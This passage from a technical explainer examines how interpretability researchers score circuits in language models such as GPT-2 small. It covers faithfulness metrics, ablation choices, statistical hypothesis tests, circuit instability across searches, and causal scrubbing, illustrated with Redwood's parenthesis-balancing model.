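They also measured how sharply the probabilities rise around the starting year, by subtracting the probability of the year before it from that of the year after. The full model scored 6.0%, the first circuit 8% and the longer one 10.5%. A circuit can therefore be close to the model on the main metric but further from it on another.

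They then reversed the test, giving the circuit the "01" prompts and the rest of the model the real ones, and the score fell to −36.6%. This is the IOI paper's completeness test with K set to the entire circuit. It would have exposed a second, separate circuit like C₂, but it could still miss a backup that relies on parts of the circuit. The Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI task, for example, depend on earlier heads for information about which name to avoid, so they would fail along with those heads. Exposing them requires removing the Name Mover Heads while leaving the earlier heads working.

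Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuit on prompts they had not used to find it. When the rest of the model received corrupted input, the circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about something that started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9% on price ranges. It recovered only 67.8% on rising lists of years, but adding an MLP layer and two heads brought this to 90.3%.

When a prompt gives the year something ended and asks when it started, GPT-2 small wrongly predicts a later year, using the same circuit. Because the researchers repeated the path patching on these prompts, their evidence ties the error to particular components more closely than the evidence from the IOI prompts does.

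None of these scores show how the MLP layers compare numbers. Hanna and colleagues found that the activations entering those layers are ordered by starting year, which the layers could plausibly use to make the comparison. But removing the directions that carry this order had little effect on performance, so they left open whether the model depends on it.

### Comparing scores between circuits

The 87% and the 89% measure slightly different things. Dividing the circuit's score by the model's makes sense for IOI, where a model with no information about the names should have a logit difference near zero. On the greater-than task, a model that reads only "01" prompts favours many wrong years, so its score can be well below zero.

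Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a formula that takes this into account:

normalised faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on clean prompts, and b′ is its score on corrupted prompts. If b′ for greater-than were −40%, an invented figure, the circuit's 72.7% would become (72.7 + 40) / (81.7 + 40), or 93%. They also ablate individual connections between components; GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. They look for circuits that contain 1–2% of the connections and recover at least 85% of performance, so "faithful" has a definite threshold.

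In the same study, they argue that researchers should judge new circuit-finding methods by faithfulness rather than by how many components the resulting circuits share with a known circuit. They found that two methods' circuits could both overlap heavily with earlier hand-made circuits but differ from each other in how well they reproduced the model's behaviour.

The baseline matters even more for the docstring circuit, which a SERI MATS team supervised by Nanda found in the four-layer model that contains head 1.4. The task is to predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The model gets this right about 75% of the time. The team suspected that the model was using more than one method, so they added extra argument names to the function to rule out all but one of them, and accuracy fell to 56%.

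They then replaced the output of every head outside an eight-head circuit with its value on corrupted prompts. Accuracy was 42%, compared with 17% for guessing and 56% for the full model. The circuit therefore recovers 75% of the full model's accuracy (42 / 56), or 64% if the guessing rate is subtracted from both numbers (25 / 39). Some heads hurt the model, and removing two of them from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%. Measured against that, again subtracting the guessing rate, the circuit recovers 45% (25 / 55). The team's summary was that the circuit recovers up to half of the model's performance, which is close to the lowest of these figures.

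Adding three more heads raised the circuit's accuracy to 58%, slightly above the full model's. By the IOI definition this larger circuit is almost perfectly faithful, though partly because it excludes heads that hurt performance. The team also warned that patching couldn't detect two of their eight heads, which supply information about position and the preceding token, because this information is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. They thought that finding any other such heads would require prompts that are not docstrings.

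### One head on ordinary text

Each of these circuits concerns a few kinds of sentence. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) instead tried to explain what a single head does on all kinds of text. The head was 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit. Two of the lead authors worked independently, and the project came out of the summer 2023 SERI MATS programme.

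McDougall and colleagues hypothesise that head 10.7 keeps the model from repeating words too readily. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This also explains its behaviour in the IOI task. The Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, so the head lowers the logit of "Mary". When the Name Mover Heads are disabled, the head has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to this effect in the two negative heads.

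The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When given a prediction of a single token, the head attended most strongly to that token in 95.7% of cases.

They then removed everything from the head's output that the hypothesis doesn't mention. At each position they kept only what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting as the next word. From that they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it was reading. They replaced the rest with averages and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical. The share of the head's effect explained is

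1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's whole direct effect replaced by its average)

The result was 76.9% on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. The test covers only what the head writes directly to the output, but McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's effect on the model's loss is direct.

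They also reported that the same procedure explained more than 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though presumably not all of those heads suppress copies. This makes the 76.9% harder to interpret. Head 10.7 scored highest, so the test does favour the right head, but a score has to be well above 50% to mean much.

The score also changes with the metric. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the model's average loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss on each token. The figures differ because increases and decreases in loss cancel in the average. Suppose removing the head changes the loss by +3 on one token and −2 on another, and keeping only copy suppression changes it by +1.5 and −1.3. The net change falls from 1 to 0.2, so the hypothesis appears to explain 80% of the effect. The total absolute change falls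 only from 5 to 2.8, so by that measure it explains 44%. Cancellation matters here because the head makes the prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it improves.

A stricter version tested whether the head decides where to attend in the way the hypothesis says. McDougall and colleagues recomputed its attention to each earlier token using only how strongly the model was predicting that token. This explained 25% of the effect. They raised the figure to 61% by counting closely related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and by fitting two parameters for every token in the vocabulary. They took the shortfall as a sign that the head has other important functions. However, the head attended most to a capitalised word in 39 of the 57 worst failures, and they suspected that in such cases it was still suppressing copies and their test had failed to detect it.

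## How much a circuit's score depends on the test

The docstring circuit recovers from 45% to 75% of its model's performance, depending on the baseline. Researchers also choose other details when they score a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined how much those choices matter by re-scoring three published circuits with small changes to the test.

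### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller and colleagues describe any ablation of a circuit in terms of six choices. The table lists them, along with the options Wang and colleagues chose when they calculated that the IOI circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference.

| Choice | Options | IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Layers, attention heads and MLP layers, neurons, sparse features | Attention heads |
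| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| What to put in its place | Zero, noise, an average, or the value on another prompt | Average |
| Where in the text | All token positions or specified ones | Specified ones |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted run | Destroy |
| Which set of parts | The circuit or everything else | Everything else |

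They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Nodes are components such as attention heads, and edges are the connections through which one component reads another's output. Ablating a node changes what every later component reads from it, while ablating an edge changes this for only one of them. Testing edges is therefore stricter when an account specifies which heads feed which. In the IOI account, for example, the previous-token heads feed the induction heads but not the Name Mover Heads. A node test leaves the connection to the Name Mover Heads intact because the heads at both ends belong to the circuit. Testing whole paths would be stricter still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left them out.

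A circuit's score also depends on the replacement value. Resample ablation replaces a head's value with its value on a single other prompt. Like mean ablation, this keeps whatever the replacement sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next. But it can also push the model towards wrong answers, as in the greater-than test.

The choices of direction and set give four tests, and researchers use two of them to show that a circuit behaves like the full model. They can run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations, or run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit. In the restoring test, the circuit's clean output also reaches components outside it, which can then help produce the answer. In the corrupting test, if the researcher ablates edges, the clean signal can travel only through the circuit. A circuit that relies on components outside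 it could therefore pass the restoring test and fail the corrupting one.

### The IOI circuit re-scored

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit instead, the scores rose substantially. With mean ablation at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, which means the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. This concerned Miller and colleagues because this version of the test best matches the hypothesis Wang and colleagues stated.

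Faithfulness measures the gap between circuit and model in either direction, so a circuit that scores above 100% also fails to match the model. A circuit at 150% would miss the model's logit difference of 3.56 by 1.78, almost four times the gap of 0.46 at 87%. The summary in the forum version of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* describes the IOI and docstring circuits as "much less faithful than reported". The IOI circuit's listed connections are enough to produce the right preference, but they make it stronger than it is in the full model, so the connections missing from the list must, on balance, weaken it.

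Resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also gave consistently lower scores than sparing the positions where the circuit's heads are supposed to act. Miller and colleagues point out that a score above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

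The score also depended on the prompts. It was higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than when the answer came first. It also rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences used to compute the averages. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. The rise is probably a measurement problem, because an average over a handful of sentences still contains some of their particular names and so adds a little noise in place of a neutral value. Averaging over more sentences fixes this, but readers can't tell from the final percentage whether that was done.

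### Averages and single prompts

Even with the ablation settled, researchers have to decide how to turn many prompts into one percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided:

average logit difference of the circuit / average logit difference of the model

The alternative is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. The two methods can give very different results. In an invented example with two prompts, the model scores 4.0 and the circuit 3.0 on the first, which is 75%, and the model scores 0.5 and the circuit 1.0 on the second, which is 200%. Averaging the scores before dividing gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%, so the circuit seems to fall slightly short of the model. Averaging the percentages gives 137.5%, so it seems to overshoot. On the real IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores by averaging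 the percentages.

Both formulas are valid, but the average of percentages depends heavily on prompts where the model has almost no preference. Suppose the model scores 0.01 on the second prompt and the circuit still scores 1.0. That prompt's percentage becomes 10,000%, which raises the average to more than 5,000%, although the circuit is off by only about 1.0 on each prompt. Dividing the averages gives almost exactly 100%. Miller and colleagues found such outliers, with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wang and colleagues' formula is more stable, but it doesn't show how far individual prompts are from the average.

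When Miller and colleagues ablated the nodes outside the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average, because otherwise researchers may have partly selected it for errors that balance out. They recommend also looking at the worst case. The gap in logits on each prompt would be more useful for this than the percentage, since the worst percentages may come from prompts where the model's logits for the two names were nearly equal.

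### The docstring and sports circuits

The other two re-tests also found that a circuit's score depended on the test. The docstring team specified its circuit's connections and token positions, but scored the circuit by ablating whole heads at all positions with resampled values. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, they found that the circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. They thought the team would probably have trusted the circuit less after resample-ablating edges, and perhaps more after mean-ablating them.

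The docstring circuit also scored much lower when tested only at its specified positions, which suggests that its heads contribute significantly at positions the published account leaves out. This result is more informative than the disagreement between mean and resample ablation because it identifies something missing from the account. The probability of the correct argument name also varied widely between prompts, as the IOI scores did.

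The third circuit came from a study by Nanda and colleagues of how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. The possible answers are football, baseball and basketball, and the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. The circuit scored far higher under mean ablation of everything outside it than under resample ablation. Under resample ablation it never chose the right sport, which is worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time.

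The corrupted prompt explains the 0%. If the clean athlete plays football and the corrupted one plays baseball, resample ablation fills the rest of the model with activations that support "baseball". Miller and colleagues did not treat the result as a refutation, because Nanda and colleagues had set out to find where the model recalls the fact, not every component involved. But it shows that the same set of components can score well or very badly depending on which activations the rest of the model receives.

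### How the ablation helps define the task

Miller and colleagues concluded that a set of prompts doesn't have a single correct circuit until someone specifies the ablation and the metric. They showed this on a tiny transformer that Tracr compiled from a short program, so they knew exactly what it computes. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge, from the input to a head in the second layer, carries only the positions of the tokens, which the model needs for the calculation.

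Whether that edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Token positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another prompt changes nothing, and the edge appears unnecessary under resample ablation. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information and breaks the model, so the edge appears essential under zero ablation. Both results are correct, because resampling tests which parts carry information that varies between prompts, while zero ablation tests which parts the computation needs in order to run at all.

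In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues overlooked the difference between zero and resample ablation when they tested three automated search methods on Tracr models. They counted the edges needed under zero ablation as correct, but the searches used or approximated resample ablation, so the methods seemed to miss parts of the circuit. Miller and colleagues matched the correct edges to the ablation the searches used, and adapted two of the methods to rank edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

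The IOI task has the same ambiguity, because GPT-2 small has to predict that a name comes next and then which name. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the first step, and mean ablation for those who want only the second. The effect of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over three-name sentences keeps the signal that a name is due, but an average over ordinary web text would mostly lose it and so behave more like zero ablation.

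Some choices in the test follow from the claim being tested. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who specify a circuit by its edges should ablate edges, and those who specify token positions should respect those positions when ablating. The remaining choices often have no clearly correct option, so they recommend that researchers describe the procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. A score such as "87% faithful" is incomplete without that explanation.

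### Hypothesis tests and random circuits

Even when a score is fully described, nobody can say whether 87% is high without knowing what other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces formal tests for this purpose and applies them to six circuits. Two are compiled Tracr circuits, where the right answer is known, and the others are the IOI, greater-than, docstring and induction circuits. The induction circuit came from an automated search on a two-layer model, and the greater-than circuit is a simplified version of Hanna and colleagues' published circuit.

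They began with three strict tests. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model on the same prompt. If the circuit is a good copy, it should score higher about half the time, and the test accepts 40% to 60%. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 above on half the prompts and 3 below on the other half passes. It therefore detects a consistent shortfall, which averages also show, but misses the wide spread that Miller and colleagues found.

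The independence test checks whether any of the mechanism lies outside the circuit. Shi and colleagues ablated the circuit and ran the rest of the model. If the circuit contains the whole mechanism, the ablated model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the intact model's score on it. They measured how strongly the two sets of scores were related, then shuffled one set many times and compared the original measurement with those from the shuffled data.

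For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues removed each of the circuit's edges in turn and compared the change in the circuit's score with the change from removing an edge that probably does nothing. They got these comparison edges by adding random paths to the circuit and removing one edge from each path. An edge in the circuit should change the score more than 90% of the random edges do, and the whole circuit fails if a single edge clearly falls short. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion had no such threshold, so a backup head passed by changing the logit difference by 0.04.

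| Circuit | Prompts on which the circuit outscored the model | Passed independence? | Passed minimality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| IOI | 24% | No | No |
| Greater-than | 7% | No | No |
| Docstring | 10% | No | Unclear |

The two compiled circuits passed every test, which is some evidence that the tests work. None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. The induction circuit did best, although it outperformed its model least often. The paper gives conflicting results for the docstring circuit. The main results list it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones. The random edges in that model had almost no effect, so they are an easy standard to beat.

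A failure on these tests is easier to interpret than a pass. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when Shi and colleagues fail to detect a difference or a relationship, so a small dataset makes passing easier. They acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests would miss a real problem. A large dataset makes the independence test easier to fail, because even a very weak relationship is detectable with enough prompts. Some prompts may be harder than others for any part of the model, which would create a relationship between the two sets of scores even if the leftover parts were not doing the task.

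When Shi and colleagues removed edges in order, starting with the least important, they could drop about half of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, and they gave the Negative Name Mover Heads as an example of the complexity behind these changes.

The study also compared the circuits with random ones, built by adding random paths from input to output until they reached a chosen size. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of their models. This is the study's best evidence that researchers had found something real.

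Beating a random 90% of the model's edges is less remarkable than it sounds, because a random circuit can fail by missing a single essential edge. Suppose a behaviour needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9. The chance that it includes all 50 is 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5%. Shi and colleagues reasoned from this that if a circuit is exactly what the behaviour needs, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as it contains the whole circuit. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit.

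Another comparison found that removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside the circuit. When the random edges could also come from the circuit itself, this was no longer true of the docstring circuit. For IOI and greater-than, resampling every edge in the model did less damage than resampling only the circuit's edges, though this pattern disappeared with zero ablation. A model that receives only corrupted activations gives its answer to the corrupted prompt, which isn't necessarily the worst possible answer. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality, especially with resample ablation.

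All these tests used the original experimental setups, so they don't remove the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues described. A circuit that beats random circuits under one ablation could still do badly under another.

### Repeating the search

A circuit found by hand usually comes from one search by one team, so there is no second circuit to compare it with. Automated methods can repeat the search many times, and researchers have used them to check whether a different sample of prompts or a different setting produces the same circuit.

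Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied a family of methods based on attribution patching. They first measured each edge's exact effect on individual prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, so an edge that matters a lot on one prompt may matter much less on another. With the faster estimates from attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Because these estimates are noisy, edges near the cutoff can easily drop in or out when a search averages the scores and keeps the highest.

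They then drew 100 new datasets by sampling prompts from the original set with replacement, and repeated the search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that overlap would share 72 edges. Overlap was about 0.8 when they instead generated new prompts from the same source or paraphrased the old ones. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

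Changing the settings had a larger effect. In a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, the overlap between one method's IOI circuit and the median circuit was 0.071. That figure overstates the problem, because the circuits had only 9 and 6 edges and shared one (1/14). The circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on about 69% of prompts, so there was little reason to expect them to overlap.

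The greater-than result from the same model is harder to dismiss. One setting gave a circuit of 10 edges and another gave one of 28, with only three edges in common. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. That score gives no reason to prefer either one, although they would lead to quite different accounts of how the model compares numbers.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. The evidence may be too noisy to identify the one right circuit, in which case more data or better estimates would help. Or several circuits may satisfy the criteria equally well, in which case more data wouldn't help choose between them. Their experiments show instability but not how much of it comes from each cause. Méloux and colleagues also count every edge equally, so the most important edges could be stable while the others change. They tested only attribution-based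 searches, whereas Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand with path patching. Variation between prompts affects any method, but the extra noise from fast estimates doesn't affect circuits traced by hand.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence for the second explanation, that many circuits are equally valid. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. Each prompt has five random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each model and condition, they searched for a circuit three times, producing 75 circuits in total. They used ACDC, an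 algorithm from Conmy and colleagues that removes edges whose ablation barely changes the output.

The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. The models still seemed to copy rare and common words by the same mechanism, though comparing the diagrams would have suggested otherwise. Edges found only for one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also showed that the representations were interchangeable. Repeated searches within a single band gave different circuits with the same function. Makou and colleagues concluded that the search algorithm returns one of many equivalent circuits each time.

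A result like this could come from tests that are too weak to detect real differences. To check, they trained small transformers on a task with two cues, one for copying from the prompt and the other for answering from memory. They confirmed by direct ablation that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules. Their procedure found the difference in the circuits' structure and function. They also repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement and got the same pattern. They did not test whether the models treat the bands differently at particular token positions or in features inside a component, and they could have missed very small differences in accuracy.

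They also measured how much scores differ between ablating nodes and ablating edges. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This raised circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Miller and colleagues had also found a large effect from this choice on IOI, but there keeping only the selected edges raised the score. No standard correction exists for a circuit tested only by ablating nodes, because even the direction of the error depends on the circuit.

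*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a preprint published two months later, reached a less reassuring conclusion. Mahale examined whether circuits could serve as evidence under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work. This depended on whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would file the same explanation if they chose different but defensible settings.

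Mahale fixed the plan in advance and ran GPT-2 small on the IOI task under 15,840 combinations of seven choices: search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short claim, such as that the behaviour comes mainly from early layers and is spread over many components. Of the combinations tested, 7,561 yielded a circuit that met the threshold.

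In 73.2% of pairs, the two combinations of test choices led to different claims. The most common claim, which placed the behaviour in early layers, came from 41.1% of combinations, and the next most common, which placed it in late layers, came from 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, reduced the share of pairs with different claims to 59.4%. When Mahale removed circuit size from the claim and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still differed on which part of the model was responsible.

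Some disagreement is inevitable with nine possible claims, so a random baseline is again essential. Pooling circuits of all sizes gave a misleading comparison, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small and so always produces the same claim. The pooled random circuits disagreed in only 67.7% of pairs, which made them look more stable than the discovered ones. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. The searches therefore find something about the model, but much less than an auditor would need.

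The two 2026 papers disagree about what the differences between circuits mean. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges do the same thing. Mahale treated this finding as the strongest objection to the study's design, because the 73.2% might then reflect only which of many equivalent circuits a search happened to pick. Mahale answered that the circuits in the grid did not behave alike. Pairs agreed about 60% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

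Both results could be right, because the two studies compared different kinds of circuits. Makou and colleagues used one search method, tuned it on the control condition to balance size against faithfulness, and changed only the input tokens. They rejected an attribution-based method because, in models above 160 million parameters, its circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Mahale used attribution-based searches throughout and varied the method itself. About a third of the surviving circuits had only 10 edges, which can connect at most 20 components, while Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads.

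Circuits that reproduce GPT-2 small well should mostly agree with one another. Mahale's circuits agree at a rate close to chance, which suggests that many of them don't reproduce the model well. If so, the study shows that defensible settings can produce unreliable circuits, but not that GPT-2 small has many unrelated mechanisms for choosing a name. Repeating the comparison using only circuits that reproduce the model closely would help to distinguish between these explanations.

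Mahale's study has other limits, some of which the paper states. It has a single author and covers one model and one task. One of the seven search objectives crashed in every run, leaving six. The threshold rule discarded 52% of the remaining combinations, unevenly enough that one of the four metrics accounts for about half of the surviving circuits. The exact percentage also depends on how the rule's claims are worded, although other size categories gave between 70% and 77%. Makou and colleagues covered more models and a second task, but copying random tokens is simpler than choosing between names and may leave less room for genuinely different mechanisms.

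## Causal scrubbing: how a hypothesis becomes a test

A faithfulness score tests a list of components but not the explanation of what they do. The IOI circuit would have kept the same 87% of the logit difference even if Wang and colleagues had described every head's job wrongly, because those heads still ran on the original sentence. Path patching tests which connections matter, but not what information they carry.

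In December 2022, Redwood published a method for testing explanations of how a model works. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a claim about what a component computes is also a claim about which inputs are interchangeable for it. If a head's output only indicates whether a text contains a question mark, its output on one text with a question mark should work as well as its output on any other text with one. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that an explanation allows in the same run and checks whether the model still performs well. According to a footnote in an earlier draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, ordinary ablations suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes.

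### From an explanation to a set of swaps

A hypothesis has three parts. The first is a graph of the model's computation, in which nodes are steps and arrows show which step feeds which. The second is a much smaller graph whose nodes are quantities a person can understand, such as "is the first number greater than 3?". The third is a mapping that pairs each node of the small graph with a node of the model's graph, without specifying how the activations encode the quantity. Anything in the model without a partner counts as unimportant. Researchers may first rewrite the model's graph, for example by splitting a head's output into two terms, as long as the new graph gives the same output on every input in the dataset.

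Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that reads three numbers and answers yes or no. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is over 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D checks whether at least one of them is. The third number and component C don't matter. Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes. The scrubbing algorithm works backwards from the output:

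1. For D, it draws a random input that agrees with the reference on whether either number is over 3. It might draw (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, it draws an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is over 3, such as (4, 1, 9).
3. For B, it draws an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number is over 3, such as (2, 3, 5).
4. For C, and for the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore, it draws inputs without any restriction.

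A now reads 4 as its first number and B reads 3 as its second, so A's output means "yes" and B's means "no". On the reference input, both would have meant "yes". If the hypothesis is right, the model still answers yes, because D needs only one "yes". If D actually needs both, the model answers no and its loss rises. The researcher repeats this for many random reference inputs and compares the average loss with the intact model's. A circuit test with resample ablation would have replaced only C's activation and left A, B and D running on (5, 6, 7), so it could not have detected the mistake about D.

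Because the references are random and each substitute is drawn at random from the inputs that agree with its reference, each node in the hypothesis keeps its usual distribution of values. The swaps remove only the connections the researcher has declared irrelevant.

Causal scrubbing uses only resample ablation, which replaces a module's output with the output it produces on another input. Chan and colleagues argue that zero ablation can be misleading about whether a part matters. Suppose a model normally answers using modules M1 and M2, but training with dropout has taught it to use M3 whenever M2's output is zero. Setting M2's output to zero barely hurts performance, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2's output doesn't trigger the backup, so performance falls.

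Causal scrubbing is a hard test to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits in models whose weights are mostly zero, which should make them unusually easy to explain. The paper was inspired by causal scrubbing, but it reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by that standard and that even one of the method's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. It used mean ablation instead.

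### Unrolling the model into a tree

In an ordinary run, each component has one output, and every later component reads it. A hypothesis may allow a component to run on one input when head X reads its output and on a different input when head Y does. To make this possible, causal scrubbing in effect rewrites the model as a tree, with a separate copy of each component for every path from input to output.

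*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) explains the difference between patching in the ordinary graph and in the tree, using an example with four components. A feeds B and C, B feeds C and D, and C feeds D, so the paths are A–B–D, A–B–C–D and A–C–D. Patching B and C in the ordinary graph can mix at most two inputs at D, because A affects D only through B and C. In the tree, A has three copies and B has two, so D can depend on three different inputs.

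According to Jenner and colleagues, this unrolling is the only way in which causal scrubbing is stricter than the related methods they examined. One of those methods comes from work led by Atticus Geiger on causal abstraction, a general theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes this theory as a foundation for the whole field. Geiger's method makes the same swap in the model and in the small graph, then compares their outputs. It can therefore include swaps that should change the answer, whereas causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged.

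Like a path-patching test, causal scrubbing always accepts the hypothesis that everything matters, because that hypothesis allows no swaps.

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood had already reverse-engineered a small transformer that classifies whether a string of parentheses is balanced, and used causal scrubbing to test its explanation of how the model works. The model has three layers, each with two bidirectional attention heads. It reads sequences of up to 40 parentheses and outputs its classification at a start token in front of the sequence. On randomly generated sequences, about 26% of them balanced, it is 99.99% accurate.

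The explanation is close to the algorithm a programmer might write. Go through the sequence from right to left, adding 1 at each ")" and subtracting 1 at each "(". The sequence is balanced if it passes both of these tests:

- **Equal count:** the total is 0 at the left end, so there are as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Horizon:** the total never falls below 0 on the way.

For example, `())(` has two of each parenthesis, so it passes the equal-count test, but it fails the horizon test at the first step because its last symbol is an unclosed opening parenthesis.

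The team believed that the model works with proportions rather than a running total. At each position, head 0.0 computes the share of opening parentheses from there to the end. The equal-count test requires this share to be exactly one half for the whole sequence, and the horizon test requires that it not exceed one half at any position. The MLP layers turn these proportions into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 move the equal-count result to the start marker, and head 2.1 moves the horizon result there.

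The simplest version of the hypothesis covers only what those three heads write directly to the output. Testing it on one reference sequence takes five sequences in all. With invented short ones, a run could look like this:

| Part of the model | What its sequence must share with the reference | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None (supplies the right answer) | It is the reference | `(())` |
| Head 1.0 | Equal-count result (pass) | `)()(` |
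| Head 2.0 | Equal-count result (pass) | `())(` |
| Head 2.1 | Horizon result (pass) | `()))` |
| Everything else | Nothing | `)(((` |

None of the four sequences given to the model is balanced. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still output "balanced", because its final state combines two passing results on the equal-count test with one on the horizon test.

The scrubbed model had a loss of 0.52, compared with 0.0003 for the intact model. The loss on a sequence is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so a confident wrong answer produces a high loss. Most of the increase came from balanced sequences, where the loss was 1.31, versus 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

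The sequence given to head 1.0 in the table suggests why. It has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but starts with ")", so it can't be balanced, and a plot of each head's contribution to the output suggested that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also detect this. The team therefore added "and starts with an opening parenthesis" to the hypothesis about what these heads check. With this change, the heads can no longer receive a sequence like `)()(` when the reference is balanced. They now sometimes can when the reference is unbalanced, which would have raised the loss on unbalanced sequences if the revision had been wrong. The loss on balanced sequences halved to 0.65, and the loss on unbalanced ones fell slightly to 0.18.

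Further versions of the hypothesis specified how the heads get their information. They claimed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 use the first parenthesis and head 0.0's output at that position, while head 2.1 uses a separate horizon result at every position. The test of the most detailed version, which combined both claims, used up to 51 different sequences in one run of the model: four each for heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1, and one for everything else.

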